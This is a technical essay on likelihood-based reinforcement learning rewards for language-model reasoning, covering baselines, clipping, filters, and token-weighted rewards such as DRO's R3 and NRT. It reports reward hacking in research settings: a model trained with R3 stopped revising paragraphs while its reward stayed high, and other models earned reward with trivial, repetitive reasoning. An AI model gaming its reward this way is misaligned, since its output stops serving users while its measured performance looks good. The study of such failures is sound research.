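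Whether reasoning appears to help on average can depend on the measure. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer starts with probability 0.5, and one reasoning step moves it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The average difference in probability is zero, but the average log-ratio is about −0.51, because the logarithm decreases more when the probability falls to 0.1 than it increases when the probability rises to 0.9.

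There is some evidence that such gains track quality, though the correlation is modest and the sample is small. Gurung and Lapata had people compare pairs of generated chapters and found a correlation of 0.33 between the readers' preferences and the relative gain across 60 comparisons.

### Why the baseline cancels

RLPR trains with GRPO by default. Without clipping, subtracting r′ only shifts all of a question's rewards by the same constant, which GRPO cancels. The same holds for RLOO and for log-ratios.

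Relative perplexity gain involves a division as well as a subtraction, so it needs a slightly longer argument. *NOVER* (2025), whose own reward ranks traces by the perplexity of the reference answer, contains a proof in its Appendix E. All traces of a question share one no-reasoning perplexity $P_{\text{base}}$. The relative change is therefore

$$\frac{P_i - P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{base}}} = \frac{1}{P_{\text{base}}}\,P_i - 1,$$

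which is the perplexity itself, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another. GRPO cancels both constants. The main text accordingly calls the baseline step redundant under GRPO and leaves it out. The proof does not carry over fully to RLOO, which keeps the multiplier. If two questions have no-reasoning perplexities of 2 and 20, the same absolute improvement counts ten times as much for the first.

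The cancellation has an odd consequence for RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues designed its baseline with care. After each update, they move the baseline model's parameters φ slightly toward the current parameters θ:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta.$$

The RLP researchers argue that the model would drift too far from a frozen baseline, and that a baseline with no lag would push the log-ratio toward zero and "invite degenerate strategies". But they sample several thoughts for each context and subtract the mean reward. The baseline score is the same for all of these thoughts, so it cancels, and RLP makes the same updates whether the baseline lags, stays frozen or is missing. The baseline still affects the logged reward, but it cannot account for the method's results, such as the rise in a 1.7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 30.3 to 36.0.

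The subtraction has more effect in an algorithm that does not compare traces of the same question. Even there, it reduces noise rather than bias, since any baseline independent of the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as Bay and Yearick note. It may also reduce noise less than subtracting the group mean does. If reasoning typically raises the score from 0.20 to 0.80, subtracting 0.20 leaves rewards of about 0.60, while subtracting the group mean centers them on zero.

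All of this assumes training treats the baseline as a fixed number, as RLP and RLPR do. If the gradient also passed through r′, the model could increase its reward by getting worse at answering without reasoning.

### What clipping changes

Clipping is what keeps RLPR's baseline from canceling. The clipped reward can be rewritten as

$$\max(r - r',\, 0) = \max(r,\, r') - r'.$$

The final r′ is the same for every trace, so GRPO removes it. This leaves max(r, r′), the original score with a floor of r′. The baseline therefore only raises scores below the floor and does not correct those above it.

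Take four traces with scores of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30, and a baseline of 0.45:

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score r | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.112 |
| r − r′ | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.112 |
| GRPO advantage of either | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −1.34 | – |
| Clipped reward | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.061 |
| GRPO advantage after clipping | −0.82 | 0 | 1.63 | −0.82 | – |

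Subtraction alone leaves the advantages unchanged. Clipping gives traces 1 and 4 the same reward, although their scores differ by 0.10. It also raises the group's mean reward to equal trace 2's reward, so training no longer reinforces trace 2 even though it scores above the baseline.

A floor also favors risky reasoning. Suppose that r′ is 0.50 and the model can open its reasoning in two ways. The safe opening always leads to a score of 0.55. The risky one leads to 0.90 half the time and 0.10 the other half, for an average of 0.50. Although the safe opening has the higher average score, its clipped reward is only 0.05. The risky opening's clipped reward averages 0.20, because the floor raises its worse outcome from −0.40 to 0. Training with the clipped reward would therefore favor the risky opening. Yu and colleagues do not test for this effect, so it is unclear how much it matters in practice.

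Clipping discards more information when more traces fall below the baseline, and early in training there may be many. Gurung and Lapata found that the plans of their untrained 7-billion-parameter model raised perplexity by 0.06% on average, making the real chapter slightly less likely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that reasoning may hurt at first because it puts distance between the question and the answer. If every trace for a question scores below r′, every clipped reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however much their scores differ.

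In *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model answers questions using a search engine, and each query is rewarded by how much the retrieved documents raise the log-probability of the reference answer. Liang and colleagues tested several ways of treating negative gains, where the documents lower that probability. When negative gains counted in full, the model learned to avoid searching, and its accuracy averaged 0.391 over seven benchmarks. Shrinking them to a tenth of their size gave an average of 0.430. Setting them to zero, as RLPR does, performed worse than shrinking them, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the loss of any signal against poor queries.

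These results support keeping some of the negative signal, but the reason for weakening it may not apply to RLPR. IG-Search adds the gain directly to the advantage of the query's tokens, so a model can avoid penalties by not searching. RLPR would first compare a negative r − r′ with the rest of the group, so a group in which every trace had the same negative gain would produce no penalty.

Thresholds keep the baseline relevant in the same way. Gurung and Lapata's model receives a stepped reward of 0 for a relative gain below 0.05%, 0.5 for a gain from there up to 1%, 0.9 up to 2%, and 1 beyond that. Suppose two plans bring a chapter's perplexity to 9.95 and 9.91. With a baseline of 10, the gains are 0.5% and 0.9%, and both plans receive 0.5. With a baseline of 10.02, the gains are 0.7% and 1.1%, and the better plan receives 0.9. *NOVER*'s proof covers the raw relative gain but not this stepped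 reward.

### The filter and the ablations

RLPR also discards questions whose rewards vary little between traces. With right-or-wrong rewards, researchers often remove questions that the model always or never answers correctly, since the model learns nothing from them. A continuous reward has no clear line between right and wrong, so Yu and colleagues use the standard deviation, which is small when a question's traces all score high or all score low.

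The typical standard deviation changes during training, so they tie the cutoff to a moving average of it. They set a scale of 0.5 for Qwen models, 0.9 for Llama and 1.0 for Gemma. It presumably multiplies the moving average, because rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so fixed cutoffs at those values would discard practically everything.

Clipping can change which questions pass the filter. In the four-trace example, it lowers the standard deviation from 0.112 to 0.061, so with a cutoff of 0.08, the question would pass only if the rewards were unclipped. The cutoff would also fall, because clipping lowers the moving average, but questions where many traces score below the baseline lose the most variation. Clipping and filtering together would therefore steer training toward questions where reasoning already helps. This effect requires the filter to use clipped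 rewards, and Yu and colleagues do not specify whether it does.

By discarding some questions, the filter also reduces the risk that a tiny fluctuation in the score determines the whole update, a risk that clipping increases. Suppose that seven of eight traces fall below the baseline and the eighth exceeds it by 0.001. After clipping, GRPO gives the eighth trace an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, whatever the size of the excess.

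In the ablations described earlier, RLPR lost 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva when it trained on r instead of the debiased reward, and 2.9 and 1.4 points when it trained without the filter. Yu and colleagues conclude that debiasing is effective, but the experiment does not show why. Training on r removes both the subtraction and the clipping, and the subtraction alone has no effect under GRPO. If the 2.7- and 2.4-point losses are real, they must come from removing the lower bound of the clipping, from that bound's influence on the filter, or both.

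They could also partly reflect chance. The TheoremQA test had 747 questions, so 2.7 points is about 20 questions. With that many questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, although testing both models on the same questions cancels some of this error when their scores are compared. Yu and colleagues report one score for each version and don't estimate how much the results vary between training runs.

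Three further runs would settle most of the question: one with r − r′ unclipped, which should match r apart from random variation; one with clipped rewards and a filter based on r; and one with r as the reward and a filter based on the clipped version. Some evidence already suggests the mean token probability can work without a baseline. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used it with neither subtraction nor clipping, and on short mathematical answers it reached an accuracy within two points of every other likelihood reward they tested. They used RLOO and smaller models, and did not compare against RLPR's version.

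### Biases that the baseline leaves in place

Subtracting the same number from every trace's score on a question cannot correct a bias that differs between traces, and clipping negative results to 0 can make the problem worse. In the example with 8/5 and 1.6, the sound trace scores 0.10. If r′ were 0.20, the difference would be −0.10, which clipping would turn into a reward of 0, the same as for a useless trace.

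The baseline can also be too low. A model that normally reasons before it answers may give a low probability to an answer placed directly after the question, simply because no reasoning precedes it. If r′ in the four-trace example were 0.25 instead of 0.45, it would be below every trace's score, and clipping would have no effect. Part of each trace's apparent gain would then come from having any text at all where the reasoning normally goes.

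*IG-Search* directly tests this problem, since its gains do not cancel. Its standard baseline is the average log-probability of the answer after documents retrieved for three other questions. These documents are irrelevant but similar in length and structure to the real ones. When Liang and colleagues used an empty context as the baseline instead, average accuracy fell from 0.430 to 0.403, the same as with no gain reward. They attribute the fall to the difference in length and position between an empty context and a full one. Using the least relevant documents for the same query gave 0.414, probably because these still contained some useful information.

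Holtzman and colleagues replaced an empty context with a neutral one. The equivalent for reasoning would be to score the reference answer after a trace written for another question. This would give a fairer estimate of how much the reasoning helps, and a better floor for clipping. But if all traces for a question shared this baseline, it would cancel in the group comparison, as any shared baseline does.

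When the model can already answer without reasoning, reasoning can add little to the reward. With an r′ of 0.95, the clipped reward cannot exceed 0.05, and small disturbances can outweigh the effect of the reasoning. Liang and colleagues give the example of a model that could already answer that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. A sensible search returned text that also mentioned 1887, and the log-probability of 1889 was −0.42 with this text, compared with −0.18 with irrelevant documents. The resulting gain of −0.24 penalized a good query. To prevent this, they set all gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. Without this rule, accuracy fell to 0.416.

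Finally, the baseline moves during training, because the model learns how the dataset's answers look. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, show how large this effect can be:

| Model | Average log-probability of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with reasoning | −4.21 | 17.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer without reasoning | −0.97 | 14.4% |
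| Trained with the log-probability reward, with reasoning | −0.79 | 43.3% |

Fine-tuning on answers alone made the reference answers far more probable without making the model more accurate, so most of that rise must come from learning the answers' format and style. Training with the log-probability reward gained 3.42 per token over the original model's score, but only 0.18 over the score of the model that had learned the answers without reasoning. The gain over a frozen baseline would therefore come mostly from style, while an up-to-date baseline would subtract the style gain as the model learned. The choice of baseline affects a group comparison only through clipping, thresholds and filters, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses the average gain to measure how useful the reasoning has become.

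### Scoring each step by its change in likelihood

A baseline can avoid canceling if it differs between traces. One way to achieve this is to score the reference answer after every reasoning step and credit each step with the change:

$$g_k = \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z_{\le k}) - \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z_{<k}).$$

Here $z_{\le k}$ is the trace up to and including step k, and $z_{<k}$ is the trace before it. If an odd spelling makes the answer a hundred times less likely throughout, both terms fall by log 100 and the change stays the same. The changes also add up to the log-ratio for the whole trace:

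$$\sum_k g_k = \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y^* \mid x).$$

The score without reasoning is thus again the starting point, and each step receives the change it makes in the answer's log-probability. If a trace raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and then lowers it to 0.2, its two steps receive 1.39 and −0.69, which sum to log 2, or 0.69. Comparing whole traces within a group would give both steps the same credit.

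Liang and colleagues describe IGPO, a method that rewards each turn of a search-using model in this way. They object that a turn includes reasoning, a query and the retrieved documents, so the change in likelihood does not show which of them helped. Notation also affects the likelihood, so a step that correctly converts 8/5 to 1.6 may lower the probability of the reference answer and be penalized.

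Negative changes are common. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured the information gain of 50,000 randomly sampled reasoning steps and found that, before training, a large fraction had a gain near or below zero. Clipping negative changes to zero, as RLPR does for whole traces, would mean the step rewards no longer add up to the trace's total gain. A trace could then repeatedly lower the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 and restore it, receiving a reward of log 5, or 1.61, for every recovery with no penalty for the drops.

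Stepwise differences cancel the fixed terms but still scale with the answer's length, because they are sums over its tokens. Liang and colleagues therefore divide by the number of answer tokens, which lets them apply the same cutoff of 0.5 to answers of any length.

Dividing by the number of tokens brings back dilution, the loss of signal from averaging the few tokens that depend on the reasoning with the many that do not. Suppose a search raises the probability of a name's first token from 0.02 to 0.80 and leaves the others unchanged. The log-probability of the name rises by 3.69. If the name has five tokens, the gain per token is 0.74, which passes the cutoff. If it has ten, the gain per token is 0.37, which falls below the cutoff, so the method treats the search as contributing nothing even though it was decisive.

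## Weighting the tokens that depend on the reasoning

Most tokens in a long reference answer are about equally probable whichever reasoning trace comes before them. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (DRO), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the few tokens whose probability depends on the reasoning, which they call reasoning-reflective tokens. A shorter name is responsive tokens.

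Xu and colleagues' main example comes from ParaRev, a dataset in which a model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. They sampled 16 responses to one question and ranked them by hand. In one trace, the model correctly identified that a section had moved earlier in the paper, while in another it gave up. Combining the log-probabilities of all the reference tokens ranked the second trace higher, because the token "2" was less likely after the first. Giving more weight to the three tokens whose probabilities varied most with the reasoning ("gives", "existing" and a period) put the two traces in the right order. None of these tokens looks important out of context, so Xu and colleagues identify responsive tokens by how much their probabilities vary rather than by their meaning.

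### Why the signal shrinks in long answers

In the datasets Xu and colleagues inspected, usually only about 2–3% of reference tokens were responsive, and in a set of non-disclosure agreements the share was often under 1%. To see how averaging affects these tokens, let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability of token t after trace i, and suppose only one of the n tokens is responsive. If trace i moves that token's probability by δ from the group's average, the mean token probability moves by δ/n. The probabilities of the other tokens fluctuate slightly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, each with standard deviation $\sigma_0$.

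If these fluctuations are independent, they partly cancel, and for large n the standard deviation of the mean is about $\sigma_0/\sqrt{n}$. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the responsive token contributes

$$\frac{\delta/n}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{n}}$$

to the advantage. If each pair of fluctuations has a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is instead

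$$\sigma_0^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \rho\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\right),$$

which approaches $\rho\sigma_0^2$ and stops shrinking. The responsive token's contribution is then about $\delta/(\sigma_0\sqrt{\rho}\,n)$. Such a correlation could arise when a trace written in the reference's style makes all the tokens slightly more probable.

Suppose the responsive token has probability 0.8 after half of the traces and 0.2 after the rest, and the probability of each other token has a standard deviation of 0.03. The table shows how much the responsive token adds to the advantage of a trace after which its probability is 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that this token alone determined the advantage.

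| Tokens in the answer | Independent noise | Noise with correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

GRPO still gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1, so noise makes up the rest.

The derivation assumes that the number of responsive tokens stays fixed as the answer grows. If 2% of the tokens were responsive at every length and all moved together, their effect on the mean would stay constant while independent noise shrank, so dilution would fall with length. Dilution therefore grows with length mainly when an answer adds text around a fixed amount of decisive content. ContractNLI, one of the DRO datasets, is close to this case. Its answers average 1,204 tokens and contain 17 judgments about a contract, with supporting evidence.

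Xu and colleagues also simulated the effect. They drew each token's probability from a normal distribution, using means and standard deviations typical of their datasets. Each simulated question had 16 traces and a reference answer of 25 to 750 tokens. They ran 5,000 trials per setting and measured how well the advantages correlated with the probabilities of the responsive tokens. The average log-probability had the lowest correlation, the mean token probability did somewhat better, and their own weighted reward did best, especially when fewer than 10% of tokens were responsive.

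The average log-probability did worst because of tokens with probabilities below 0.01. A negligible change in such a probability can move its logarithm between about −4 and −25. Xu and colleagues attribute most of these tokens to differences in style or formatting between the model and the reference. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) found a related problem in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher. When the method selected training tokens by differences in log-probability, 8.26% of the selected tokens had low probability under both models. Moving toward differences in probability reduced this share to 0.29%.

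The simulation supports the arithmetic of dilution, but it partly assumes that the weighted reward will work. It gives responsive tokens higher variance, and the reward gives more weight to high-variance tokens. The simulation doesn't test whether high-variance tokens in real answers reflect the quality of the reasoning.

### The R3 reward

DRO's reward is called the Reasoning Reflection Reward, or R3. For trace i, it is

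$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,\mathrm{clip}\big(p_{i,t},\, \lambda_{\text{low}},\, \lambda_{\text{high}}\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\omega\sigma_k}}.$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token t's probability across the traces sampled for the question. The softmax turns these standard deviations into weights that sum to 1. The parameter ω sets how strongly the reward favors tokens with larger standard deviations, and with ω = 0 all the weights are equal. Xu and colleagues used values of ω between 1 and 2, depending on the dataset.

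Clipping replaces probabilities below about 0.05 with 0.05 and those above about 0.85 with 0.85. A token whose probability stays above 0.85 after every trace, or below 0.05 after every trace, then adds the same amount to every reward, so small fluctuations in its probability no longer affect the reward.

Suppose a ten-token reference has one responsive token, eight predictable tokens and one awkwardly worded token. After a sound trace, the responsive token has probability 0.60, each predictable token 0.90 and the awkward one 0.01. After a flawed trace that matches the reference's style, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.96 and 0.04. In a group of these two traces, the standard deviations are 0.20, 0.03 and 0.015. With ω = 2, the responsive token's weight is 0.135 instead of 0.10.

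| Reward | Sound trace | Flawed trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.596 | −0.515 | −0.080 |
| Mean token probability | 0.781 | 0.792 | −0.011 |
| Weights without clipping | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.005 |
| Clipping without weights | 0.745 | 0.705 | 0.040 |
| R3 | 0.741 | 0.687 | 0.054 |

Both plain averages prefer the flawed trace. Weighting and clipping each correct the order, and clipping contributes more to the final gap.

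The weights have a modest effect because a probability cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5. With ω = 2, no token can receive more than about 2.7 ($e^{1}$) times the weight of a token that never varies. In a 258-token answer, the average length in ParaRev, a single responsive token would have at most about 1% of the total weight. But when noise dominates the advantage, doubling a token's weight nearly doubles its influence. The paper's illustration of responsive tokens uses log-probabilities, whose standard deviations can be much larger, so the weighting would favor responsive tokens far more strongly if the implementation also used them.

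Clipping can also remove useful information. If better reasoning raises a decisive token's probability from 0.001 to 0.04, R3 treats both values as 0.05. A question that is very hard for the model may therefore produce no signal, even when some traces are closer to the answer than others.

### Results against the plain averages

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on ParaRev, ContractNLI and the medical questions of RaR-Medicine. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports. The ParaRev and RaR-Medicine scores are win rates against the untrained model, judged by OpenAI's o4-mini, so 50 means no improvement. ContractNLI is scored by macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores over three labels, and FinQA is scored by whether the answer is correct.

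| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| With clipping | 55.1 | 53.4 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| With clipping and weights (R3) | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |

The average log-probability scored only 49.5 on ParaRev and 73.6 on ContractNLI. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, by contrast, found that the log-probability was the only reward to perform well in all their setups.

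The gain from R3 is smallest on FinQA, whose answers average six tokens, which is consistent with dilution. The gain is not largest on ContractNLI, which has the longest answers, but the scores there are on a different scale. Weighting contributed more than clipping on ParaRev (2.7 of the 3.5-point gain) and less on RaR-Medicine.

R3 also learned faster. Xu and colleagues counted the training steps that the mean token probability needed to reach its best score, and the steps that R3 needed to reach the same score:

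| Dataset | Mean token probability | R3 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRev | 288 | 96 | 3.0× |
| RaR-Medicine | 256 | 128 | 2.0× |
| ContractNLI | 320 | 208 | 1.5× |
| FinQA | 384 | 320 | 1.2× |

Xu and colleagues report a two- to threefold speed-up on the three long-answer datasets, but their counts give a factor of only 1.5 for ContractNLI. These runs used neither of DRO's other safeguards, and performance eventually collapsed with either reward, slightly earlier with R3. Xu and colleagues suggest that R3's weights can amplify differences between traces when there is little real variation to learn from.

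### Weighting tokens by how hard they are without reasoning

R3 needs a group of traces to find the responsive tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, choose the weights before looking at any trace. Their method, Native Reasoning Training (NRT), gives more weight to tokens that the model finds difficult without reasoning. Let $b_t$ be the probability of reference token t directly after the question and the earlier answer tokens. The reward is a weighted sum, with one of two sets of weights:

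$$R(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t \propto \frac{1}{b_t} \quad\text{or}\quad w_t \propto -\log b_t.$$

As in RLPR, the method subtracts the no-reasoning baseline and clips the result before comparing traces within the group. With inverse-probability weights, the difference before clipping has a simple form:

$$R(z) - R_{\text{base}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t - b_t}{b_t}.$$

This is the sum of the relative gains in each token's probability.

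These weights counter dilution much more strongly than R3's. In the earlier example of the five-token surname, only the first token depends on the reasoning. That token's probability is 0.05 without reasoning, 0.02 after the wrong trace and 0.80 after the right one. The scores below are calculated before any baseline subtraction, with weights that sum to 1. For R3, ω = 2 and half of the traces in the group are right.

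| Reward | Wrong person | Right person |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| R3 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| NRT, inverse-probability weights | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| NRT, negative-log weights | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The drawback is that a token can be difficult because of its wording. Suppose an odd spelling has probability 0.001 without reasoning and 0.004 after a trace that happens to match the reference's style. With inverse-probability weights, the increase adds 3 to the reward, as much as raising a decisive token from 0.2 to 0.8. Negative-log weights are much safer, because the spelling then adds about 0.02 and the decisive token 0.97.

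Researchers disagree about whether improbable tokens are signal or noise. *OptProver* (2026) trains a model to prove theorems by comparing better and worse outputs. It down-weights tokens that are improbable under a reference model, on the grounds that they usually reflect noise or unfamiliar data. R3's lower clipping limit reflects a similar view.

NRT has a partial safeguard because it replaces the baseline model with the current one after every training step. As the model learns the dataset's spellings and formats, those tokens become easy to predict without reasoning and lose their extra weight, though tokens with unpredictable wording would keep theirs.

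### What the NRT experiments support

Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 questions from the Tulu 3 instruction dataset, with reference answers averaging 416 tokens. They compared the weighted rewards with the arithmetic and geometric means, and with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. The table gives their overall scores on nine benchmarks:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
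|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Inverse-probability weights | 38.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Negative-log weights | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

For the two Llama models, the overall scores are roughly two points higher than the average of the nine scores listed in the paper, but the order is the same either way.

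Both weighted rewards beat the arithmetic mean on all three models, but the evidence that they are better than the geometric mean is weaker. The geometric mean beat both weighted rewards on Mistral and beat inverse-probability weights on the larger Llama model, although Wang and colleagues write that the weighted rewards consistently gave the best results.

The geometric mean may do well because it depends on the ratio by which each token's probability changes, so it already gives more weight to difficult tokens. The same small rise in probability counts about 20 times as much for a token at 0.05 as for one at 0.99. This weight depends on the token's probability after each trace and doesn't require a baseline model.

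Wang and colleagues also sorted the reference tokens by how uncertain the fine-tuned model was about them, to see which became more probable. Inverse-probability weights raised the probability of the most uncertain tokens by up to 15% relative to that model, while the arithmetic and geometric means barely raised it. Yet the geometric mean matched or beat inverse-probability weights on the benchmark average for two of the three models, so making uncertain reference tokens more probable is evidently not necessary for better reasoning.

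Some of that increase may come from direct training on the answers. NRT keeps the reference-answer term of the gradient, and the choice of reward changes its strength. With inverse-probability weights, as the paper writes them, each reference token has weight $p_t/b_t$ in this term, which is about 1 when the trace changes nothing, the same as in supervised fine-tuning. With the arithmetic mean, the weight is $p_t/n$, which is hundreds of times smaller for a 416-token answer. The experiments therefore change both the reward for the trace and the strength of direct training on the answers. Stronger training on the answers cannot fully explain the higher benchmark scores, though, because the log-probability reward also has a weight of 1 and scored below the arithmetic mean on all three models.

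Training on the arithmetic mean produced especially poor reasoning. On both Llama models, the traces quickly became short and repetitive, and a judge model rated them poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that predictable answer tokens let the model earn a good reward with trivial reasoning. Their references are much longer than those in RLPR's experiments, which average about 13 tokens, so predictable tokens may be diluting the reward in a setting where RLPR's developers did not test it.

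### Tokens that respond to style

Neither method distinguishes a token whose probability depends on what a trace concludes from one whose probability depends on how the trace is written. In the example with 8/5 and 1.6, only the first token of the reference varies in probability, and it is more probable after the muddled trace than the sound one. R3 gives that token the most weight and so strengthens the reward's bias toward the muddled trace.

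An example in the NRT paper shows how much style can matter. The question is when Louis Braille died, and the reference answer is 1852. The fine-tuned model gave this answer a probability of 0.31 without reasoning. The model trained with the arithmetic mean mentioned "March 6, 1852" in its trace, but then gave 1852 a probability of only 0.04. The geometric-mean model's trace stated that Braille died in 1852, but the probability was still only 0.14. The model trained with inverse-probability weights also had the right year in its trace, and gave it 0.50. These are four different models, so the traces alone do not explain the differences. Still, a model can include the right year in its trace and then give it a low probability.

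He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, provide more systematic evidence from a related problem. They measured how the probability of each token in 400 mathematical reasoning traces changed when the prompt described the solution as either brilliant and correct or terrible and wrong. The largest changes were mostly in words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". The probabilities of digits and mathematical operators usually barely changed. Of the tokens whose probabilities changed substantially under both prompts, more than 91% moved in the same direction, even though the prompts had opposite meanings.

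He and colleagues accordingly give less credit to sensitive tokens, the reverse of R3's approach, and report better results than ordinary GRPO. Their finding may not fully apply to reference answers, where a digit can depend heavily on which trace comes before it. They kept each trace fixed, so the preceding calculation already determined most digits. But the study shows that a large change in probability is poor evidence that a token carries the content of an answer.

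Xu and colleagues have some evidence that DRO does more than teach the reference's style. Supervised fine-tuning on ParaRev's reference answers lowered the win rate to 43.1, so imitating the references directly made the model worse. DRO raised word overlap with the references only slightly, from 56.4% to 61.7%, while a model rewarded for overlap reached 77.2%. Large-scale copying therefore cannot explain the results, but these figures do not show why individual tokens received high weights.

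### Estimating variance from a few traces

DRO computes each token's standard deviation from 16 traces, an estimate that is typically off by about 18% if the probabilities are normally distributed. This error hardly affects the weights when ω is small, but rare successes are a bigger problem. If only 5% of traces reach the right conclusion, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 does, in which case the decisive token looks unresponsive and gets no extra weight. If one trace succeeds and raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.15, half of what it would be if eight had succeeded. R3 is therefore least able to detect a decisive token on the questions where a successful trace would be most informative.

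The same estimates determine which questions DRO uses. Its filter discards questions whose responsive tokens vary little, measuring variance only over the 10% of reference tokens with the highest standard deviations. RLPR's filter uses a reward averaged over all tokens, so noise from unresponsive tokens can let an uninformative question through. Xu and colleagues compared the two filters with R3 as the reward:

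| Filter | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Variance over all tokens | 58.6 | 55.2 |
| Variance over the top 10% of tokens | 59.8 | 55.7 |

The more selective filter helps, but it does not isolate the responsive tokens. If 2–3% of an answer's tokens are responsive, at least two-thirds of the top 10% are ordinary tokens that happened to vary more than others. The filter also keeps only 18% of the data on ParaRev and 16% on RaR-Medicine.

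### The model that stopped revising

On ParaRev, training with R3 alone could produce a model that returned every paragraph unchanged. In one such run, the model briefly tried different edits and then almost completely stopped editing, while its reward stayed high. An unchanged paragraph is a poor answer to the task. In an earlier version of the DRO paper, a GPT-4o judge preferred the original paragraph to GPT-4o's revision only 13.2% of the time.

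Xu and colleagues explain that when the model fails to find useful edits, it is most certain of the reference if it avoids changes. A revision probably keeps much of the original text, so a trace that recommends no changes still makes most of the reference predictable. The problem does not show up in R3 because R3 scores the reference answer instead of the model's own. Comparing traces within the group does not help either, because GRPO amplifies any remaining small differences in R3.

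DRO addresses this by checking the final answers. For each question, a reference copy of the model writes up to ten yes/no criteria, based on the question and the reference answer, and then judges whether each sampled answer meets them. If all the answers in a group fail the basic criteria, DRO excludes the group from training, a step Xu and colleagues call rubric-gating. The reward for the remaining groups still comes only from R3.

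Using the same judgments as part of the reward worked much worse:

| Training | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score alone | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| R3 alone | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Equal mix of R3 and rubric score | 54.6 | 52.1 |
| DRO, with R3 and gates | 63.7 | 57.6 |

The model still gave up on revisions under the mixed reward because groups of unchanged paragraphs contributed to training. With the gates, answers to unseen ParaRev questions met 81.4% of the criteria, up from 46.2%. Full DRO also includes the variance filter, which brought R3 to 59.8 without gates. The gates therefore account for roughly 4 of the 6 points that separate DRO from R3 alone on ParaRev.

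Like R3, the gates depend on a single reference. The instructions for writing criteria require the reference answer to satisfy all of them, so a good revision that takes a different approach can fail. The ParaRev evaluation also depends on a single reference, because the judge chooses the revision that better reflects the expert's changes. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human references in training with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRO's win rate fell from 63.7 to 57.4 on ParaRev and from 57.6 to 55.1 on RaR-Medicine. Claude's own answers had win rates of 58.9 and 56.5, slightly higher than those of the models trained with them as references. On HealthBench, a separately built medical benchmark, training on RaR-Medicine raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 0.6 points and a 4-billion-parameter model's by 2.1.

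## What side-by-side training comparisons show

Most of the ablations described so far changed one part of one method, but a few studies keep the training method fixed and change only the reward. Much of their apparent disagreement about which reward is best comes from differences in the length of their reference answers and in how they measure success.

### Separating right responses from wrong ones

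Before training, researchers can check whether a reward ranks right responses above wrong ones. Yu and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on 50 general and 50 mathematical questions with human-marked responses.

Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, mean token probability had an AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a trained verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. On mathematical questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.95 and the verifier 0.92. Mean token probability improved on the verifier by at least 2% there, which puts it roughly level with the rule-based checker.

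This measure is hard on a checker that only accepts or rejects, because two responses with the same verdict count as a tie. If the checker accepts a share a of the right responses and a share b of the wrong ones, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

An AUC of 0.61 means that the share of correct answers the rules accepted was only 22 percentage points higher than the share of wrong answers they accepted. If they accepted no wrong answers, they accepted 22% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, so this sample may be unusually hard for such checkers.

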